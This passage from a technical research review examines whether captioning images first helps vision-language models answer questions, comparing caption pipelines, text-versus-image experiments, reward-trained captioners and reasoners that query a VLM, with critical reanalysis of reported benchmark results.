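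These losses also include the effect of changing models, because each VLM answered from the image, but Qwen2.5-72B answered whenever a caption was used. If Qwen2.5-72B is weaker than the VLM it replaced, captions will look worse than they are. The effect is probably small for most of the models, because Qwen2.5-72B was only slightly less accurate than GPT-5 when both read the same captions.

A VLM that answers questions well doesn't necessarily describe images well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images, but Claude's captions scored 17.2 points higher than LLaVA's. Choosing what to mention without a question as a guide is a separate skill that ordinary benchmarks don't test.

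### Longer captions and longer instructions

Longer captions help with omissions, but only up to a point. Yang and colleagues compared captions from several instructions. A request for a very short caption produced 21 words on average, "Describe this image in detail" produced 317, and a request for a very long and detailed caption produced 471. Accuracy, averaged over 25 categories of question, rose by 33.8 points from 21 words to 317, and by another 0.35 points from 317 to 471.

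The first few hundred words of a caption helped most where the missing information was text. Accuracy on the wording of product pages and the layout of documents rose by 41 to 56 points, because a short caption has no room to copy out labels and headings. Accuracy on robot scenes rose by 6 to 34 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the captioners had not picked up the detail in these scenes, so more words could not supply it.

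Yang and colleagues also gave the captioner a list of all 69 kinds of information to cover and told it to skip any that did not apply. This produced the longest captions of all, about 650 words on average according to their supplement. Accuracy was lower than with the request for a very long caption in 23 of the 25 categories, by 10.8 points on average. The largest drop, 33.1 points, was on specialised content in documents, such as the figures in a financial report.

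Judging by the captions, this may be because many models wrote only a brief, generic phrase under each heading, where a free description would have included the actual numbers and names. Stronger models were affected too. GPT-5's overall score fell from 89.8 to 83.2, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's barely changed, from 81.0 to 80.2. A list of 69 topics is very different from a single question, so the result isn't evidence against question-aware captions in general. It is consistent with Gou and colleagues' finding that models write better captions when the request resembles the ones they trained on.

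More recent captioners also write captions of different lengths. In *CapProbe*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 13 VLMs the same plain request for a detailed description. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 561 tokens per image, and its captions supported correct answers to 68.7% of the questions. GPT-5.5 used 222 tokens, and its captions supported correct answers to 47.5%. Length alone doesn't explain the gap, because two versions of Qwen3.5 scored almost the same (61.1% and 61.9%) although the first used 553 tokens and the second 409.

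### Why the studies disagree

The different results must come mainly from the questions, not the choice of captioner. InternVL3-14B wrote the captions for Fu and colleagues and was also tested in CaptionQA, where its very long captions scored 16 points below GPT-5's. Yet its middling captions worked nearly as well as the images on several popular benchmarks.

Most benchmarks ask one or a few questions about each image. Some of those questions can be answered without the image, and many others concern its main subject, which any reasonable caption will mention. CaptionQA removes the questions that need no image and asks about 50 questions per image. GPT-5's loss of 9 points means that its caption fails on four or five questions per image that the model could answer from the image itself. A benchmark with one question per image will usually miss these failures, though users will encounter them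 if they ask about those details.

CapProbe has even more questions per image, with 25,650 questions about 346 images, or about 74 each. Huang and colleagues divided each image into regions, including background such as sky and walls, and had models write questions about every region. Annotators then checked that each question could be answered from the image. With Gemini 3.1 Pro's captions, the best of the 13 sets, the reader answered 69% of questions correctly, declined 26% and got 5% wrong. With the other models' captions, the reader got an even smaller share of all questions wrong but declined more. By this test, current captions are much more likely to omit a detail than to mislead the reader about it. They were weakest on object counts, camera angle, and attributes such as colour and material, and strongest on scene type and the identity of the main objects.

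Gemini's lead may be partly due to how the questions were written. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote notes on each region, and then Gemini and GPT-5.5 used those notes to write the questions, so the questions may favour the sort of detail that Gemini tends to mention.

The scores also depend on the reader. The captions that scored 68.7% with Qwen3-32B as the reader scored 43.3% with Qwen3-8B and 78.2% with Llama-3.1-8B. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to how readily each reader declines to answer. Declining earns nothing in CapProbe, so a reader that guesses will score higher from the same caption. The top three captioners ranked in the same order with all three readers. A figure like 68.7% is therefore useful for comparing captioners, but it doesn't measure how much of an image the caption conveys.

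Neither kind of test matches ordinary use. Popular benchmarks understate what captions lose, for the reasons above. Dense tests probably overstate it, because they give details that few people would ask about the same weight as any others. One CaptionQA question about a figure from a research paper is whether the quality scores are to the left or right of their rows. Few readers of the paper would care, but none of the 24 models' captions led to the right answer. Yang and colleagues based their list of information on the needs of real applications, which justifies the categories better than it justifies each question.

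The same split between general and detailed questions appears when a model has both the image and a caption. *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that, in all four VLMs tested, adding the model's own caption alongside the image raised accuracy on questions about the whole scene and lowered it on questions about details.

Stored images are a practical case between the two extremes, since someone captions the image before the question is asked. Of the GPT-4o-mini captions that fell short in Kim and colleagues' test, 78 still partly supported an answer and only 14 gave too little support. Most of the inadequate captions therefore described the right subject but lacked one detail. A caption of a video-game frame did not identify the seeds in the player's hand, and a caption of a whiteboard calendar did not mention that some dates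 were crossed out.

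## Experiments that give the same content as text and as pixels

When a caption replaces a photograph, the model loses whatever the captioner left out and receives the rest as words instead of visual tokens. To separate these two effects, researchers use content that they can present in either form, such as a maths problem that they can type or show as a picture of the printed page. Any difference in accuracy then comes from how the model processes each form.

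The model may still misread the picture. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) controls for this by also testing models on text extracted from the image. The total gap then splits into two parts:

text − image = (text − extracted text) + (extracted text − image)

Some of the accuracy a model loses when given pixels instead of text comes from misreading. The rest comes from working from the image, even when the model can read the words. If this second loss is large, a caption can help a model that can already read the image well enough to write the caption itself.

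### Plots, mazes and puzzles

*IsoBench* (2024) was an early test of this kind, with 1,887 examples in four domains. It presents a mathematical function, for instance, as a plot, a formula or code. When asked whether a function was convex or concave, Claude 3 was right 91.4% of the time from the formula and 49.6% from the plot, which is no better than chance. GPT-4 Turbo did better with the plot, scoring 74.8%, against 65.6% with the formula. The same content can be harder in one format than in another, since a plot shows the bend directly and a formula requires some calculus.

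In the same year, Wang, Ming and colleagues published SpatialEval, which poses questions about maps, mazes and grids as text, as an image, or as both. VLMs often did no better than language models that had only the text, and they made little use of the image when the text was sufficient. *Compose and Fuse* (2025) reran part of IsoBench with newer models and similarly found that adding the image to an equivalent text improved accuracy little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it slightly.

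Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CrossMath*, built a set of maths problems for this comparison, presented as text, image or both. They conclude that VLMs have a reasoning gap between text and vision. They also made versions of the images without borders, on a coloured background, and in another font and colour, because a model's performance may depend on the style of image.

### Printed questions

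The most detailed study of this kind is by Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*. They tested seven VLMs on seven benchmarks, which cover school maths, exam questions, science, programming, research papers and Wikipedia pages. Each model received the questions in five ways:

- as text
- as an image containing both the question and the instructions
- as an image of the question, with typed instructions
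- as an image, with a request to transcribe it and then solve the problem in one response
- as an image to transcribe, followed by a separate request to answer from the transcript

The last of these is a caption-only pipeline with a nearly perfect caption. The table shows percentage results on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems. The final column is from a follow-up test in which the image also contained the sentence "Please think step-by-step."

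| Model | Text | Image | Own transcript | Image with "think step-by-step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 | not tested |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 | 87.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 40.4 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 55.1 | 73.2 |

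Only two of the seven models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, did much worse with the image than with the text. Both recovered fully when they answered from their own transcripts, so they could read the problems, and misreading explains none of Qwen3-VL-8B's 63-point gap. GPT-5.2 lost 28 points when it answered from its transcript, so transcribing the image first can also lower accuracy.

Some of these scores depend more on the instructions than on whether the problem was shown as text or as an image. Pixtral-12B solved nearly three-quarters of the problems when told to think step by step, but almost none without that sentence, even when the problems were given as text. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score fell from 94.9% to 4.5% when the problem stayed in the image but the instructions were given as text.

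The gaps were smaller on other benchmarks. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, models scored an average of 5.3 points lower with images than with text. InternVL3-8B lost 26 points, while the other six models lost an average of less than two.

### Fonts and real documents

Sun and colleagues also varied the look of the printed text. Changing the font or colours shifted accuracy by as much as 38 points, and a handwriting-style font lowered it the most. Most models kept their accuracy at half the original resolution, but their accuracy fell sharply below that.

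Illegibility alone does not explain the handwriting result. In a sample of 50 school science questions in that font, InternVL3-8B transcribed about 98% of the words correctly but answered only 68% of the questions correctly. It scored 90% on the full benchmark in the standard font. However, the samples were small, and a single misread word can lead to a wrong answer.

Sun and colleagues say these results contradict an earlier finding by van Sprang and colleagues (2026) that fonts make no difference. But the two studies measured different things. Van Sprang's group tested whether a model gives the same answer to both forms of a question, and a model can give the same wrong answer to both. They also excluded questions that were longer than 800 characters or contained mathematical notation, which made misreading less likely.

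With real documents, the gap sometimes reversed, and models scored higher from images than from text. On questions about research papers, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% from the text and 77.3% from images of the pages. Sun and colleagues think this is because VLMs see many such pages in training. But GPT-5.2 also scored 70.9% when the researchers rendered the papers' plain text as images, without the original layout. Familiarity with the pages can therefore explain only about 6 points of the 25-point difference. The rest may come from a problem with the text version of the test, perhaps in how the models handled a very long prompt.

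The Wikipedia test did not give the same content in both forms, because the screenshots came from pages whose wording had sometimes changed since the benchmark's passages were written. When the researchers rendered the original passages as images and gave the instructions as text, the average score was 5.1 points higher than with text alone.

### Shorter reasoning

Sun and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to models' tendency to skip reasoning when a problem is shown as an image. In their example, a woman hiking a 12-mile trail wants to average 4 miles per hour and has covered 6 miles in 2 hours. The question is how fast she must walk the rest. Given the problem as text, Qwen3-VL-8B worked out that she had one hour left for 6 miles and answered 6. Given the same problem as an image, it wrote only "12". Across all of GSM8K, its responses averaged 617 characters with text and 32 with images.

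They then classified 5,245 wrong answers by type, using categories that GPT-5.2 proposed and people reviewed. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of the errors with images and 11.1% with text, while the shares of factual and logical errors hardly changed. This fits the idea that the models had the same knowledge with images but skipped the working. The support is weak because the difference in calculation errors was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared errors within the same model and benchmark. Human and GPT-5.2 labels also agreed only moderately, and factual and logical errors were the hardest to tell apart.

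Response lengths are better evidence, but they fit only one of the two models with a large gap on GSM8K. InternVL3-8B wrote slightly more with images than with text (142 words against 131) and still lost 35 points. On MMLU it wrote 122 words with images and 5 with text, and did far worse with images. It often used those words to transcribe the question before answering, so a long response can contain little reasoning. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their evidence for the cause as "correlational and intervention-based" and not fully causal.

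The step-by-step instruction is the most direct test of their explanation. It closed about 90% of Qwen3-VL-8B's gap on GSM8K without any change to the model or any caption. Decoding and rendering also differed somewhat between the two runs, but probably not enough to account for 56 points.

### Training on the model's own reasoning

A model that reasons well from text but badly from images can be trained on its own text answers, a method Sun and colleagues call self-distillation. The model answers training questions presented as text, and the researchers keep the responses that reach the right answer. They then show the model each of those questions as an image and train it to produce the response it gave to the text. The training adjusts only a small set of weights added to the language model and leaves the image encoder fixed. For GSM8K, training took about 7,000 examples and two hours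 on one graphics processor.

After training, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on GSM8K problems shown as images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, while its accuracy on the text versions stayed at about 94%. Its responses to images grew from 4 words to 110. In a similar run, keeping the wrong responses in the training data changed accuracy by only about a percentage point, so the model was mostly learning to write out its reasoning. Training the image encoder instead of the language model gave 85.3% accuracy on images.

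Some of the other gains are less impressive than they look. After training on MMLU, Qwen3-VL-8B's gap on that benchmark shrank from 7.4 points to 0.5, mostly because its accuracy with text fell from 78.4% to 72.2%. Its accuracy with images rose by less than a point. Training InternVL3-8B on maths images raised its MMLU accuracy from 33.9% to 68.0% with images, but also from 59.8% to 75.2% with text, because the model had not been reasoning enough in either form.

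Results were mixed on images that contain more than printed text. Accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points on the version of MMMU-Pro that puts the whole question, including any figures, in an image. On the standard version, which gives the question as text and only the figures as images, InternVL3-8B gained 6.4 points after training on GSM8K and 7.2 after training on MMLU.

### Captions of simple scenes

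Most pictures, unlike printed questions, have no exact transcript. *Caption This, Reason That* comes closer to ordinary captioning but still controls the content, using scenes of everyday objects in four possible places. Because a computer generated the scenes, the researchers could also supply true captions, such as "A benches located at the top left". The questions are about an object's category or location, sometimes with distractor objects in the frame or other frames in between. The hardest questions combine several comparisons.

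The table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy in per cent. The last column is for a version of the model that was trained on 100,000 examples of similar combined tasks and then answered from images without captions.

| Task | Images | Own captions | Own captions and images | True captions | Images, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 83.7 | 85.0 | 77.5 | 81.7 | 89.7 |
| Location | 44.3 | 73.0 | 54.5 | 99.3 | 78.7 |
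| Find an object by category | 55.9 | 77.9 | 54.1 | 78.1 | 72.8 |
| Find an object by location | 57.5 | 75.6 | 55.8 | 66.0 | 75.4 |
| Remember a category | 78.6 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 84.9 | 82.3 |
| Remember a location | 42.2 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 89.6 | 69.9 |
| Hard combined task, category | 39.3 | 45.3 | 46.0 | 52.3 | 68.0 |
| Hard combined task, location | 29.3 | 46.7 | 36.5 | 61.3 | 73.7 |

The model was more accurate with its own captions than with the images on every task, and the gap was much larger for location than for category. Adding the images to the captions lowered accuracy in seven of the eight rows, and on plain category questions accuracy fell below that with images alone. The lack of a written description therefore doesn't fully explain the model's lower accuracy with images. It seems that the visual tokens interfered with the model's use of the description or that the model gave them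 too much weight.

Larger models benefited less consistently. With its own captions, GPT-4o improved from 89.0% to 97.3% on location and from 83.5% to 93.4% on remembering a location. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also gained on all the location tasks but lost 1 to 11 points on every category task. A model that recognises objects well from pixels gains little from naming them first, and its captions can introduce mistakes.

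The training results are the table's best evidence about the cause. The researchers trained the model to give only the final answer, with no caption or written reasoning. It then scored within about a point of what it had scored using its own captions on remembering locations and on finding objects by location, and 27 points higher on the hard location task. So the model could learn to use locations directly from its visual tokens, at least for scenes and tasks like those in its training. On MMMU-Pro, its score rose by only half a point.

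### True text can be worse than the image

Perfectly accurate text does not always give a model its highest score. In the table above, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better at finding objects by location with its own captions than with true ones, although its own must have contained some errors. On questions that compared the categories of two objects, it scored 92.7% from the images and 82.7% from the true captions. GPT-4o scored above 95% with true captions on the task of finding objects by location, so those captions contained the necessary information. The smaller model was apparently worse at using the terse true captions than its own wording.

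Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima found more exceptions in *What Makes a Gavagai?* (November 2026). Their test uses generated pictures of animals with an unusual surface, such as a horse covered in sheep's wool. The model sees one example of an unnamed concept and up to five non-examples. It has to work out whether the concept depends on shape, texture or pattern, then decide whether a new picture fits. If the example is a woolly horse and a non-example is a scaly horse with the same markings, the concept must be wool.

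The researchers gave 16 open models the same 1,809 puzzles in several forms. In one, the model chose each picture's three attributes from a list, then solved the puzzle using its own choices as text. In another, it received the true attributes as text. In a third, it also received the rule and only had to apply it. Each score below is the average of the model's accuracy on pictures that fit the concept and its accuracy on pictures that do not, so guessing gives 50%.

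| Model | Images | Own readings as text | True attributes as text | Rule given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 53.0 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 97.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 61.0 | 54.1 | 55.3 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.9 | 71.4 | 77.7 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.1 | 71.9 | 84.9 | 100 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 61.7 | 68.1 | 95.9 | 100 |

Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma 4 12B scored lower when given the true attributes as text than when given the images. Qwen3-VL-2B was close to guessing in both cases, so its result means little, but Gemma 4 12B's result is stronger evidence. Gemma 4 12B did best, at 69.2%, when the examples came as text and the new picture as an image. Ogata and colleagues conclude that changing the format is itself an intervention, and that a model's score from true text is not an upper limit on its score from images.

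The same table shows whether each model struggled more with perception or reasoning. InternVL3.5-38B gained 28 points when true attributes replaced its own readings and only 4 more when it was also given the rule, so its main weakness was perception. Qwen3-VL-32B gained 6 and 22 points from the same changes, so its main weakness was working out the rule. A better captioner would therefore help InternVL3.5-38B far more than Qwen3-VL-32B.

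The step from images to the model's own readings comes closest to testing captions, because the same model supplies the information in both cases. Across the 16 models, this step changed scores by −8 to +7 points, with an average gain of under two points. Ogata and colleagues infer that images lower scores because models misread them, not because models reason badly over visual input. That inference goes a little too far, because most models scored near the guessing rate in both forms, which leaves little room for a difference. The three strongest models in the table gained 5 to 6 points.

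### How much of the benefit comes from text

Two models that process images equally well can show very different gaps between text and images if they write out their answers differently. Part of the apparent advantage of captions therefore comes from writing out intermediate steps, which a model can also do when given the image. For Qwen3-VL-8B on printed maths problems, this part was about nine-tenths of the gap. *TokenSwap* (2026) similarly found that models trained to reason at length lost 10.1% on average when images replaced some of the text, while other models often lost more than 15%. More training compute alone made little difference.

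Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse with its own captions and the images together than with the captions alone, so writing things out does not explain everything. For that model, the information was more usable as words than as visual tokens, in the sense defined earlier for a reasoner with limited abilities. This effect ranges from almost 29 points on simple locations to about 5 points for the stronger models on the animal puzzles.

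Training on tasks that resemble the test can remove much, and sometimes all, of text's advantage. It is uncertain how far this extends to varied pictures, because the gain from training on MMMU-Pro ranged from almost nothing to about 7 points. Newer models may need no special training on the simplest material. InternVL3.5-8B and GPT-5.2 solved maths problems as well from an image as from text, so converting the image to text could not by itself have improved their results. On the animal puzzles, Gemini 4 Argon scored 90.4% directly from the images, a higher score than 14 of the 16 open models achieved when given every attribute correctly in text.

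## Caption pipelines compared with direct image models

People who build complete caption pipelines usually change several things at once. They pair one company's captioner with another's reasoner, add a checking step, and compare the result with a single VLM that answers once. Many of these pipelines beat the VLM. Looking at each added part separately and checking whether the VLM's score is believable helps show how much of the lead comes from the captions.

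### The winner of the 2025 SeePhys competition

Liang and colleagues developed their physics system on 200 questions, ranging from middle-school to doctoral level. Answering directly from the images, OpenAI's o3 scored 55.5% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.0%. The researchers then built their pipeline in steps:

1. Gemini describes the diagram by filling in a fixed template for physics problems, and o3 answers from this structured caption (61.5%).
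2. o3 follows strict rules for writing its final answer, so that the answer is easier to mark (63.5%).
3. o3 also receives the original image (65.5%).
4. A second model reviews the answer and corrects it if necessary (66.0%).

In whole questions, Gemini alone got 116 right, and the four steps added seven, four, four and one.

The structured captions scored 3.5 points higher than Gemini, a lead too small to distinguish from luck. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 3.5 points for Gemini's 58% on 200 questions. On another 200 questions of the same kind, Gemini could easily have scored anywhere from 51% to 65%.

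The full pipeline's lead of eight points is harder to attribute to chance. Both systems answered the same questions, so the lead's statistical significance depends on how many questions only one of them got right. A net lead of 16 questions would be significant if there were fewer than about 65 such questions, but Liang and colleagues do not report the number. They also tried 15 variants with captions or rephrased questions and only two direct baselines, all on the same 200 questions, which makes it more likely that the best pipeline scored well by luck.

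Even if the lead is real, the captions may not have caused it. Answer formatting and a second opinion would probably help a direct image pipeline too, but neither baseline had them. The pipeline also combined Gemini's reading of the diagrams with o3's reasoning. When o3 answered from its own plain captions, it scored 57.0%, getting only three more questions right than it did from the images.

The choice of captioner mattered much more. When the captioners were told to record coordinates and the relations between components, o3 scored 49.5% from its own captions and 59.0% from Gemini's. Gemini scored 41.5% from o3's captions of this kind, compared with 58.0% from the images. The researchers did not include Gemini answering from its own captions, which would be the natural comparison with the best baseline.

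### Two readings of the geometry results

Liang and colleagues also tried captions on two versions of MathVerse, a set of geometry and other maths problems with diagrams. In Vision Intensive, the question is text but leaves out properties that a reader can see in the diagram. In Vision Only, the question is printed in the image. The table shows accuracy in per cent when o3 wrote the captions.

| Reasoner | Intensive: image | Intensive: caption | Intensive: both | Only: image | Only: caption | Only: both |
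|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 64.5 | 82.5 | 86.3 | 67.6 | 60.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.3 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 62.0 | 60.3 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60.2 | 79.3 | 85.5 | 44.8 | 59.4 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.0 | 74.9 | 72.6 | 8.6 | 66.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.3 | 63.2 | 60.3 | 7.1 | 61.9 | 59.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | – | 71.9 | – | – | 68.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B (text only) | – | 63.5 | – | – | 61.5 | – |

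o3 scored 18 points higher on Vision Intensive when its own captions replaced the images, but seven points lower on Vision Only.

Some of the direct scores look implausibly low. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 72B score 7.1% and 8.6% on Vision Only, but Gou and colleagues measured 41.0% and 47.3% on the same version for models of the same name and size. The prompt or the marking probably failed in the lower set. Sun and colleagues saw a similar collapse on printed maths problems when only the placement of the instructions changed. The captions therefore did not raise the 7B model's ability by anywhere near 55 points.

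The direct Vision Intensive scores of o3 and Gemini may be too low as well. Vision Only should be harder than Vision Intensive, because the model must also read the question from the picture. With captions, o3 did much worse on Vision Only, but with images alone it did slightly better there than on Vision Intensive. If something lowered its direct score on Vision Intensive, part of the 18-point gain from captions is an artefact.

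The table is more useful for separating the effects of the captioner and the reasoner. A stronger reasoner helped more than a stronger captioner. On Vision Intensive, with o3's captions and no images, accuracy ranged from about 63% with the smallest reasoners to 83.0% with Gemini. With o3 as the reasoner and three different captioners, it ranged only from 76.3% to 82.5%.

On Vision Only, the choice of reasoner made little difference. From the same captions, the small text-only Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.5% and o3 scored 60.3%. The captions may have left out parts of the printed question, so that no reasoner could solve those problems, or o3, which could read the question while writing the caption, may sometimes have included a solution for the reasoner to copy. o3 gained 15 points when it could see the images again, which fits the first explanation better.

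Liang and colleagues conclude that captions consistently improve reasoning across models, but their results include exceptions. On the Vision Intensive version, o3 scored 60.0% when given both the images and captions written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, lower than with the images alone. It scored 76.3% with only those captions. Gemini and Claude Opus 4 also scored lower on this version with both the images and Qwen's captions than with the captions alone.

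### Rewarding captions that lead to right answers

Gou and colleagues released the system with their reward-trained captioner in June 2025 as RACRO and later renamed it RAPID. For each training question, the captioner writes four question-aware captions, and a text-only reasoner answers from each one. A caption's reward R is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, apart from the small penalty for outputs that contain no description. Each reward is then compared with the others in its group:

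Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average R) / standard deviation of R

If two of the four captions lead to the right answer, those two get an advantage (A) of +1 and the others get −1. If only one does, it gets about +1.7 and the other three get about −0.6. A question on which all four succeed or all four fail provides no signal.

Training changes the captioner to increase this objective:

average over captions of min(rᵢAᵢ, clip(rᵢ)Aᵢ) − β × drift

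Here rᵢ is the probability of caption i under the updated captioner, divided by its probability under the captioner that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio within a narrow band around 1, which limits how far one batch can move the captioner. The drift term measures how far the captioner has moved from a reference version of itself, and β is 0.001. The reasoner does not change during training.

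One of the paper's examples is a bar chart of fuel consumption for five cars. Before this training, a 3-billion-parameter captioner described the chart and copied the table of prices and top speeds below it, but gave none of the bars' values. After training, it listed miles per gallon for every car. The question is how much fuel a car would use over 51,000 motorway miles. The caption gives 33 miles per gallon, which works out to about 1,545 gallons. The nearest option is 1,500, which would require 34 miles per gallon, so the caption may be off by one mile per gallon and still earn the full reward. In a comparison of 100 pairs, human judges preferred the trained captions in 62% of cases and the untrained ones in 6%, but this does not settle whether captions stay readable under this kind of training.

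The next table shows what each part contributed with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the captioner and Qwen3-8B as the reasoner. Scores are averages over seven sets of maths, science and logic problems. The reasoner receives the captioner's tentative solution as well as its caption, so the researchers trained the captioner to solve problems before training it to write captions.

| Captioner | Answering directly | With Qwen3-8B as reasoner |
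|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.0 | 47.5 |
| After training on solutions | 45.9 | 50.5 |
| After training on captions too | 44.7 | 53.2 |

The main reported gain is 11.2 points, from 42.0% to 53.2%. Almost half of it came from adding Qwen3-8B, before any training. The pipeline leads the best direct version in the table by 7.3 points. The reasoner was also instructed to keep the tentative solution unless it had enough evidence that the solution was wrong, so some correct answers may depend little on the caption.

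Stronger VLMs benefited less. With the same reasoner, the full method added 14.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, 11.2 for the 7-billion version and 3.7 for the 32-billion version. On MMMU, it lowered the 32-billion model's score by about a point. Gains from larger reasoners also leveled off. With the 7-billion captioner, moving from an 8-billion-parameter reasoner to a 14-billion one added only 0.4 points.

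Gou and colleagues also tested whether captioning first helps when the reasoner is no stronger than the captioner. They used the trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for both stages and let it see the image in the second stage, which made this a caption-assisted pipeline. The pipeline scored 46.1%, compared with 44.7% when the model answered directly, and they conclude that putting perception into words first is beneficial in itself. But caption training had slightly weakened the model's own reasoning. The model had scored 45.9% directly before that training, and a further round of training on solutions brought its direct score back to 46.0%. The pipeline scored only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points higher than these.

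The most informative comparison is with two VLMs that contain Qwen3-8B, the language model that the caption pipelines used as their reasoner. Keye-VL-8B scored 58.6% and InternVL3.5-8B scored 60.3%, while the caption pipelines scored 53.2% with the 7-billion-parameter captioner and 55.9% with the 32-billion-parameter one. The language model did better when trained to take images than when reading captions, although the captioners were also older than the two VLMs. The advantage of the caption pipelines was their lower training cost. The researchers estimate that InternVL3.5-8B took about 860 times as much training computation as the 7-billion-parameter pipeline, whose two training stages cost around $250.

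### Reasoners that ask for more detail

A reasoner that can ask questions about the image should recover some of the details a caption omits. In Be My Eyes, Huang and colleagues trained a small VLM to answer such questions, using conversations about 12,145 problems in which GPT-4o acted as both the reasoner and the VLM. The table shows accuracy in per cent with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the small VLM.

| System | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
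|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with the image | 68.3 | 56.7 | 65.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4o as text-only reasoner | 64.6 | 49.9 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| Same, one exchange only | 64.0 | 48.3 | 67.2 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as reasoner | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.7 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, question only | 54.8 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 42.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 with the small VLM beat GPT-4o on three of the four benchmarks, by as much as 12 points on MathVision. But R1 also beat GPT-4o on MathVision with no information about the image, so most of that lead must come from R1's stronger mathematics. MathVista is better evidence that the conversation with the VLM helps, because it nearly doubled R1's score there and raised it above both GPT-4o's score and the small VLM's 65.1%.

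The first two rows compare GPT-4o with and without direct access to the image. When it relied on the small VLM's descriptions instead, GPT-4o scored 3.6 to 6.8 points lower on three benchmarks and 2.7 points higher on MathVista. These differences depend on how well the 7-billion-parameter VLM interprets images compared with GPT-4o, so they don't show how well GPT-4o could have done with better descriptions.

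Limiting the conversation to one exchange, with no follow-up questions, lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.8 points. On most questions, the first description was apparently either good enough or too flawed for follow-up questions to fix.

*SeeingEye* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the small VLM tools as well. This 3-billion-parameter "translator" can crop the image or run text recognition on it, and it keeps a written record of its findings with a rating of its confidence. An 8-billion-parameter text-only reasoner reads the record and either answers or sends back a request, for up to three rounds. In one example, the question is about an animal in a poster, but the first description mentions only a church building. The translator then divides the image into a four-by-four grid, describes the part that contains the poster and finds a person holding a dove.

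The pair scored 60.78% on MMMU, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has nearly three times as many parameters in total, scored 51.56% with one attempt per question. When Zhang and colleagues scored it on the best of three attempts, it reached 60.67%, one fewer correct answer than the pair on MMMU's 900 questions. The two systems also cost about the same, at 1.2 cents per question.

The best-of-three result does not show that the pipeline's whole advantage came from extra computation. That figure probably counts a question as correct if any of the three attempts was, because whole runs over 900 questions rarely differ by nine points. A real user could match it only by knowing which attempt to trust. However, the baseline looks low. Gou and colleagues list 69.0% on MMMU for the same 32-billion-parameter model, well above the pipeline's score.

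The evidence for repeated requests also has a problem, because Zhang and colleagues report two different scores for three rounds on the version of MMMU-Pro with the question inside the image. In one set of results, accuracy rose from 34.2% with one round to 36.8% with two and 44.6% with three. But their main results list the three-round system at 33.3% on that version and 44.6% on the standard version. If the main results are right, three rounds did no better than one.

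### Unreliable answers about the image

Asking more questions helps only if the reasoner can cope with wrong answers. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, built the VisualNoiseQA benchmark to test this. A text-only reasoner can't see the image, so it asks a VLM questions about it. The VLM answers each question five times. The reasoner receives one of these answers, chosen at random, along with the number of the five that agree with it.

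In one case, the reasoner must determine where a woman is relative to a man. The VLM repeatedly places her behind him but also describes the two as walking arm in arm. A careful reasoner can detect the conflict and infer that the man and woman are side by side. A weaker one queries the VLM to confirm that she is behind him, gets agreement in four of five answers, and accepts the claim.

The benchmark has 1,000 questions. A question qualified if the VLM got it right in only one to five of 11 attempts and at least one person could solve it by questioning the VLM without seeing the image. The table gives accuracy in per cent with InternVL3.5-8B as the VLM. The reasoner is Qwen3.5-122B, the strongest overall of the eight tested, and it was instructed to track how likely each answer is.

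| Type of question | VLM alone | Qwen3.5-122B questioning the VLM | People questioning the VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 27.0 | 48.6 | 72.0 |
| Charts | 35.7 | 59.8 | 86.0 |
| Specialist knowledge | 25.2 | 61.0 | 69.3 |

The reasoner outperforms the VLM partly because the researchers kept only questions that the VLM usually fails. The gap between the reasoner and people is more informative. It means that the conversations could yield far more correct answers than the reasoner got from them, though including only questions that a person had solved favours people somewhat.

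People began with a broad request to describe the scene 97% of the time, compared with 75% for Qwen3.5-122B and 38% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. In later rounds, 23% of the small model's queries were requests for the VLM to confirm an existing assumption, compared with 13% of people's. The small model's reported confidence was also slightly higher for wrong answers (0.93) than for right ones (0.89). A reasoner like this would gain little from unlimited access to the captioner.

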